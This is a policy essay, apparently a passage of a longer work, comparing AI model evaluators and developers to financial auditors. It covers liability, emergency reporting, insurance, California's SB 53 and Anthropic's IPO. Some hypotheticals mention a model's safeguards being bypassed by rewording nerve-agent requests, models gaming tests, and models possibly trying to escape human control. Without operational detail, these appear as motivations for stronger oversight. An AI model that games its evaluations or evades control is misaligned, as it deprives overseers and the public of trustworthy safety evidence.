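Langenbucher, who opposes holding AI gatekeepers liable without proof of fault, draws a more cautious lesson from accounting. Accountants have established principles, but AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. AI laws are new, vague and likely to change. If auditors were liable whenever a model proved "unfair", they could lose a lawsuit over a word that had no settled meaning at the time of the audit.

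AI also has no profession that matches the independent auditor. Some firms that check AI systems are consultants, who aren't expected to be very independent, while others carry out narrow product-safety assessments. New specialist firms don't have reputations to protect, as established audit and law firms do, so they may gain more by giving clients overly positive certificates. If the law made these new firms liable for every failure, Langenbucher expects they would carry out excessive and inefficient checks.

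Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, has a related worry about loss of control. Cotra thinks the science is not yet mature enough to justify talk of "auditing" (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Developers don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test only because training taught it to game the test.

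Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer. A developer would state specific safety claims, and evaluators would publicly report whether the claims held up. If Larkfield claims that its monitoring system reads everything its internal AI agents do, Osgood can look for actions that the system missed. If Osgood found that the system missed 3% of them, that would refute the claim, even if people disagreed about what "safe" means. But Larkfield could choose easy claims. Accounting rules set out what Tarn Valley must report, and someone would similarly have to decide which claims every AI developer must make.

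Langenbucher's argument is persuasive against liability without fault, but it leaves the case for a public duty intact. The duty that the Supreme Court described in *Arthur Young* didn't give investors damages either, and regulators enforce it through standards and discipline. Langenbucher's alternatives could support a similar duty for AI auditors:

- **Accreditation.** AI gatekeepers would have to show competence and independence, as the EU's notified bodies do.
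- **Transparency.** The gatekeepers would publish their testing methods in aggregate, and give each client a compact certificate or score.
- **Client governance.** The developer would have a body like an audit committee to deal with the gatekeeper, including people who can translate between engineers, lawyers and directors.

The compact score is the least convincing of these for frontier models. If Larkfield scored 88 out of 100 because its model passed every test except the one on nerve agents, the score would reassure the people who most needed to know about the failure. METR's table of what it could and couldn't discuss is far more useful.

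Publishing methods can also make tests easier to game. Langenbucher wants developers to learn the standards early so that they can design products to meet them. That makes sense for a hiring tool, but a developer that knows the exact nerve-agent questions could train its model to refuse only those. Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria from such gaming. Osgood could publish the kinds of test and the pass marks while keeping the questions secret.

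### A danger found a week before release

Suppose Larkfield plans to release its model next Monday. This Monday, Osgood finds a way around the safeguards that gets useful help with a nerve agent in 18 of 20 attempts. Osgood tells Larkfield's head of safety the same day. On Wednesday, Larkfield replies that it will release the model on schedule and fix the flaw in about four weeks. Osgood has signed an agreement to keep non-public information confidential.

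| Osgood's role | What it can do before the release |
|---|---|
| Private consultant | Press the managers and resign, but not tell outsiders without breaking its contract |
| Research evaluator on terms like METR's | Publish a general conclusion if it can finish in time, though Larkfield may redact the evidence |
| Appointed auditor under the Illinois law | Press the managers and describe any breach of Larkfield's framework in the yearly report |
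| Government institute | Alert other officials, who can stop the release only if a law lets them |

The right to publish may not help much in a single week. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on November 5, 16 weeks later. METR was reviewing a company report, not trying to stop a release, but careful reports take time. Osgood could write a two-sentence warning much faster. If its agreement followed the Evaluator Forum's letter, it could also go straight to Larkfield's board, which might overrule the managers.

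An auditor under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act would have to go further, but the Act's timetable is too slow here. If Osgood reported to the board on Thursday, Larkfield would have until Friday to notify the regulator. If Larkfield didn't, Osgood would have until Monday to do so, and by then the model could have been released. The section also covers illegal acts that affect a company's accounts, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

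A version for AI would therefore need a different trigger and a shorter deadline. An evaluator who finds a serious and imminent danger would tell the managers and the board at once. If they hadn't delayed the release or fixed the problem within 24 hours, the evaluator would have to tell a designated government body. That body would need staff who understand the finding. It would also need the legal power to delay the release, because a warning alone wouldn't prevent the harm.

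Osgood shouldn't tell the public first. If it announced on Friday that it had found a way around the safeguards, criminals could start looking for it as soon as the model came out on Monday. Loyalty to the public can require keeping the flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, and then publishing what happened.

If no such procedure exists and Larkfield won't act, Osgood should break its promise and warn the authorities. A promise to protect trade secrets can't reasonably require silence about a way to kill people. But Osgood might face a lawsuit and would probably lose its access, so it should have protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbors for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. These should expressly cover emergency reports.

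Evaluators will sometimes be wrong, and a false alarm is expensive. Suppose a four-week delay costs Larkfield $20 million, and a real flaw has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm before it is fixed. The expected harm from a real flaw is then $100 million, so delaying is worthwhile if at least one warning in five is correct. An evaluator that raises the alarm after every odd result would be right less often than that. The government body should therefore be able to ask a second evaluator to try to reproduce the finding over the weekend.

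### Could insurers do the job instead?

An insurer might have the power that Osgood lacks. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to systems in which the government licenses private verifiers but developers choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to retain such verifiers, and Connecticut has created a pilot program for up to five verifiers. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake.

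The Institute for Law and AI explains why insurers sometimes act like private regulators. Safer customers cost less to insure, so an insurer can win business by helping customers reduce their risks. Once it has sold a policy, it makes more money if the customer has fewer accidents. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and fit devices that monitor driving.

If Larkfield couldn't legally release a model without insurance, its insurer could threaten to refuse cover until Larkfield fixed the nerve-agent flaw. No research evaluator can do that. The insurer might still hire Osgood to do the testing, but Osgood would no longer need to please Larkfield.

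But insurance discourages a risky release less when the policy's limit is far below the possible harm. Suppose the policy pays at most $1 billion. A 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster then costs the insurer only $10 million on average, and it might offer to cover the release for an extra $12 million. Larkfield would rather pay that than lose $20 million by waiting, so it would release a model whose expected harm is $100 million. The insurer also pays only for harm that Larkfield is legally liable for. Compulsory insurance would therefore protect the public best against harms that a court can trace to the developer and an insurer can afford.

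Insurers also may not want the job. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

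That problem should be smaller with a frontier developer, because an insurer covering one large company could demand access before signing. Insurance could change who hires the evaluators, but the insurer would still need competent ones, along with good tests and rules on conflicts of interest.

### Would developers stop letting evaluators in?

Developers might respond to a reporting duty by refusing evaluators access. Audit clients keep sharing information with their auditors because they need a clean opinion, as the Supreme Court pointed out in *Arthur Young*, but a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily doesn't need anything from them.

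Suppose evaluators with good access find ten serious dangers a year, and developers fix seven of them after a private warning. Suppose also that a reporting duty would get every danger evaluators find fixed, but would lead developers to cut access so much that evaluators found only six. The duty would then make people less safe, because developers would fix six dangers instead of seven. It helps only if evaluators still find more than seven.

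There is a little evidence about how developers react to criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that a risk report from Anthropic didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. But this is only one company, and it had just publicly promised to admit evaluators. A critical review is also much less threatening than a call to a regulator.

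Compulsory access would largely solve the problem, since Larkfield couldn't avoid the duty by refusing to let evaluators in, and no rival could gain by doing so. From 2028, Illinois will give auditors a legal right to the materials they reasonably need. Larkfield's staff could still answer every question truthfully and volunteer nothing, as audit clients sometimes do. Evaluators who work on site and can talk to engineers privately have a better chance of learning of problems they didn't know to ask about.

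A broad duty to report every concern should wait until developers are required to give evaluators access, but a narrow duty could start sooner. Evaluators could refuse to sign any confidentiality agreement that doesn't let them tell a named government institute about a grave and imminent danger that the developer has failed to deal with. Larkfield might turn Osgood away for insisting on this exception, but if all twelve members of the Evaluator Forum did the same, Larkfield would have far fewer evaluators to choose from.

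## Does the auditor's duty extend to AI developers themselves?

An AI developer can owe the public an auditor's honesty but not an auditor's independence, because it can't be independent of itself. The rules for audited companies are a better model for developers. California has already applied some of these rules to catastrophic AI risks. A developer that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, must also follow the original rules in its dealings with investors.

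### The case for extending the duty

When Larkfield AI releases a model, it publishes a system card, a document describing the tests it ran and what they found. It also publishes its safety framework. A hospital that is deciding whether to use the model may have little else to go on. The argument for treating Larkfield like an auditor runs as follows:

1. People outside Larkfield have to rely on someone's word about how dangerous its models are.
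2. Larkfield gives its word in its system cards and safety framework.
3. Few outsiders can check it.
4. Anyone who gives strangers their word about a serious danger, knowing that the strangers can't check it, owes them an auditor's candor.
5. So Larkfield owes the public an auditor's candor.

The first three premises are mostly true. Evaluators such as METR can now check some claims, but even METR had to let Anthropic remove much of the evidence from a report. Premise 4 is harder to assess because "an auditor's candor" could mean two things. If it means telling the truth even when it is unwelcome, the premise is plausible, and it also applies to Tarn Valley's finance chief, who knows things about the pumps that no investor can check. If it means an auditor's impartial judgment, the premise is false, because nobody expects the finance chief to be impartial about Tarn Valley.

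Larkfield is in the finance chief's position. As a judge of its own models, it would fail every part of the SEC's independence test: it profits from a good result, it would be checking its own work, it manages the company under review, and it advertises the product. Congress faced the same problem with company accounts in 1933, and it made companies hire an outside auditor instead of ordering them to be impartial about themselves. If a law declared Larkfield an independent judge of its own models, readers might mistake its system cards for audit reports and stop asking for real ones.

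Someone could reply that Tarn Valley has an auditor and Larkfield may not. A company that builds a model, tests it and pronounces it safe, with no outside check, is acting as both developer and auditor and should accept the duties of both. The publisher of *Good Housekeeping* had to take care in awarding its seal partly because it had presented itself as a disinterested expert.

This reply shows that an unaudited developer owes the public more than an audited one, but not that the developer can do an auditor's job. A defendant without a lawyer also takes on two roles, and a judge's order cannot give the defendant a lawyer's detachment. Larkfield can partly make up for the missing check by publishing the results that count against it, giving enough detail for others to repeat its tests, and admitting that nobody outside the company verified the system card. It could print "unaudited", a term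 accountants already use, at the top of the card. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the latest quarterly accounts in Anthropic's share-sale filing are "unaudited".

Larkfield also has a reason to protect the public as the maker of the dangerous product, apart from any comparison with auditors. Courts have held since *MacPherson* that a careless carmaker can be liable to a driver it never dealt with, whether or not it vouched for the car. The same reasoning suggests that Larkfield must take care not to injure strangers, even if it publishes nothing about safety.

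### What an audited company has to do

US securities law gives Tarn Valley four duties that would transfer well to a developer.

Tarn Valley must not mislead investors, even with statements that are literally true. If it reports that orders from its biggest dealer rose 20% but leaves out that the dealer has stopped paying, that half-truth can be fraud. Larkfield would be telling the same kind of half-truth if it reported in its system card that a model refused 98% of requests for help with nerve agents, but left out that simply rewording the requests got help in 18 of 20 attempts.

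A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and the accounts are fair. They also certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud by managers. Knowingly signing a false certificate can lead to prison. Larkfield's chief executive and head of safety could sign each system card on similar terms. This would give the chief executive a strong reason to ask whether anyone had found a way around the safeguards, though it wouldn't make either signer impartial.

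Tarn Valley must also keep accurate records and maintain internal controls, which are procedures that prevent or detect errors and theft. Congress imposed this duty in 1977, after the foreign-bribery scandals that had led Amerada Hess to investigate itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later required managers to assess the controls every year and, at larger companies, an auditor to give an opinion on them. At Larkfield, one control might be software that stops staff from using a new model until someone has logged its weapons tests. The log is as important as the restriction on use. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An engineer who writes up a skipped test three months later, after an accident, may make the decision to skip it sound more reasonable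 than it was.

Finally, Tarn Valley's officers and directors must not lie to Lowe & Pike, or pressure or trick it into accepting misleading accounts. They would break this rule if they moved pumps overnight from a warehouse the auditors had counted to one they hadn't. A developer would be doing much the same if it gave Osgood a model with stronger safeguards than customers will get, or trained the model on Osgood's secret test questions. This duty transfers best, because it places almost no burden on an honest developer and an outside check is of little use without it.

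### How California's SB 53 compares

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) partly overlaps with the Illinois law. It defines catastrophic risk the same way and applies most of its rules to developers above the same revenue threshold.

| Duty of an audited company | What SB 53 requires of a large AI developer |
|---|---|
| Make no misleading statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its own framework |
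| Have top officers certify reports | Nothing |
| Keep records and internal controls | Publish a safety framework, including governance practices for carrying it out, and follow it; keep anything it redacts for five years |
| Don't deceive or obstruct the auditor | Nothing specific |

The law also requires developers to make disclosures. When Larkfield releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't see the summaries sent to the office. Larkfield must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk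 of death or serious injury.

SB 53's bar on false statements exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Larkfield's managers sincerely but wrongly announce that a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, and they never looked at the test results. They acted in good faith but unreasonably, so Larkfield has broken the law. The main federal rule against securities fraud is less strict, because investors have to prove an intent to deceive, or at least recklessness. SB 53's bar isn't limited to published statements, so it probably also covers a lie told privately to Osgood, though it probably doesn't cover a developer that simply withholds a document.

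One commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk encourages companies to avoid the subject, since silence is never false. Securities law has the same weakness. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the main anti-fraud rule's ban on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. Congress had already addressed this weakness by requiring companies to file regular reports, and SB 53 similarly requires a summary of risk assessments with each new model. The objection still applies to interviews, blog posts and other voluntary statements. A chief executive who speculates publicly about what a future model might do takes on a legal risk that silence would avoid, but the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should keep that risk small.

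Enforcement is much weaker than in securities law. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. A company that repeats a false claim might face several penalties, and the publicity could cost it more than the fines. But nobody injured by the claim receives any money from the fines.

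SB 53 also leaves out the auditor. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe an approach that relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify what they report. They think California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. That understates the problem, because the state receives summaries that the developer wrote, and no California law currently requires anyone else to test whether they are true.

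### Gatekeepers inside the company

Even if Larkfield can't be independent of itself, some of its staff might be independent of the managers who want to release a model.

Most large companies have internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to the board, not to the managers they check. In 2002, internal auditors at the telecom company WorldCom discovered that managers had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. When the finance chief asked them to postpone their work, they went to the board's audit committee instead. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the fraud.

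Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider what such a team could check at an AI developer:

- **The model**, for example whether its safeguards reliably block dangerous requests.
- **The systems around it**, such as who can copy the model's files.
- **Governance**, such as who can override a decision to delay a release.

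Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues report that major releases come about every 110 days, so three could pass between yearly audits. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence in late 2025 that anyone was checking how developers governed themselves, since outside evaluators had concentrated on models. That makes governance a sensible place for internal auditors to start.

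An in-house team can see secrets that a developer might not show outsiders, but its independence is more doubtful. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a permanent internal head of the team could bring in outside specialists. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice are already expected to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management works. But internal auditors can do little if the directors want a release as much as the managers do.

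Safety staff can act sooner than auditors if they have the power to delay a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes how Anthropic makes these decisions. Before each release, a team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model or restrict access to it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether risk assessments and the plans based on them are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

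Sharma thinks formal authority isn't enough. A board should also work out what a 90-day delay would cost before it approves a launch, and anyone who overrides a safeguard should record the reasons before the release. If four weeks of delay cost Larkfield $20 million, 90 days would cost about $64 million. Larkfield's head of safety will find it much easier to ask for a delay if the board has already set that money aside.

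The head of safety also needs protection from the chief executive. If the chief executive can fire them, they are in the same position as the audit partner whose job depends on keeping Tarn Valley as a client. Pay is a problem too. An audit partner can't own shares in a client, but technology companies often pay their staff partly in shares. If the head of safety holds $5 million of Larkfield stock, recommending a delay that lowers the share price by 4% would cost them $200,000. Larkfield could reduce these pressures by letting only the board dismiss the head of safety and by paying them entirely in cash.

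Employees who can't stop a release can still report a danger. In the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed more cases than auditors did. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they tell a newspaper. They must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Larkfield must also let these staff report anonymously inside the company, and usually has to share their reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

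The legislature removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed. Osgood's testers aren't Larkfield's employees, even when they work in its offices, so they probably can't rely on these rules, although they may see the same evidence as Larkfield's staff. California could close this gap by adding outside evaluators to the definition.

### Can an employee put the public first?

Employees can't put the public first in everything, because they owe their employer loyalty and Larkfield couldn't function if every engineer followed their own idea of the public interest. An engineer who believes chatbots make teenagers lonely may argue, refuse the work or resign, but may not publish the company's source code.

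The public can still come first on a narrow set of dangers. The engineers' code requires members to put public safety first even when they work for a company. Nothing about that rule is specific to building bridges, so the head of safety at an AI developer could accept a similar one.

The conflict of loyalties is often smaller than it seems. If Larkfield has promised to test every model and a manager skips a test, an employee who reports it is holding the company to its promise and is disloyal only to the manager. A securities lawyer who reports a fraud to the directors is in much the same position. The case is harder when the whole board supports a lawful release that the head of safety believes could kill people. Loyalty to the company then conflicts with public safety, and the head of safety should refuse to approve the release and warn the authorities.

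Any employee should refuse to take part in serious harm. Accepting that duty doesn't make an AI developer's head of safety impartial, so outsiders have more reason to trust that person's warnings than their reassurances.

### When a developer sells shares to the public

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its plan to sell shares. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged it to pause the sale until it had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development (Law360, *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Anthropic went ahead, and on November 19 shares it had sold for $83 began trading at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

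Anthropic's financial auditor now owes investors the duty that the Supreme Court described in *Arthur Young*. The auditor's work includes checking whether the accounts properly describe computing and other commitments that Rijo puts at about $895 billion, but it gives no opinion on whether the company's models are safe.

A model's dangers enter a developer's accounts mainly when they cost money. If a criminal used Larkfield's model to kill 60 people and Larkfield would probably have to pay their families $2 billion, the company would have to record that loss, and its financial auditor would check the estimate. Before the deaths, the accounts might contain nothing about the danger. The auditor also reads the rest of the annual report for anything that contradicts the accounts, but doesn't test its safety claims. A reader who sees a famous audit firm's name in the same document could easily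 assume the firm had tested them, which would be a new kind of expectation gap.

The listing changes the company's own duties more. Suppose Larkfield sells shares, and its registration statement falsely claims that it tests every model for hacking ability before its staff can use it. The retired teacher buys 100 shares at $83 each, and they lose half their value when the truth comes out. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, the teacher could claim about $4,150 from Larkfield without proving that anyone was careless. The teacher couldn't recover that money from the financial auditor, which vouched only for the accounts. If a criminal used the model to steal a hospital patient's records, the patient couldn't sue under section 11.

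The threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to tell investors about dangers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Rijo writes that a week later the company added that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Anyone could read these disclosures, not just shareholders.

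Critics still thought Anthropic's IPO filing included too little about public safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing gives little space to the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger.

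Their complaint is as much about the law as about Anthropic, because securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. If Larkfield is worth $200 billion and expects to pay at most $100 million over a fatal accident, the accident might cost shareholders 0.05% of their investment. That could be immaterial to them however many people died, unless the accident also drove away customers or brought new regulation. SB 53 has the opposite limit, since it doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage. The two laws complement each other, but the theft of one patient's records could easily fall outside both.

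Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that status doesn't bind it to the public as an auditor is bound. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Balancing these is weaker than "ultimate allegiance", which settles who comes first in a conflict. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, the requirement also doesn't give directors a duty to the people affected. Only shareholders with a sizable holding can sue to enforce it.

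The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer to an auditor's independence. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they can generally elect a majority of the board. But the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors have little power to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma explains that they must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing, and keep them until the case ends.

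The trust could still help, because the directors it elects could choose Anthropic's outside evaluators and set their terms, much as an audit committee does with a financial auditor. Managers could then no longer drop an evaluator on their own over a report they disliked, although the board still could.
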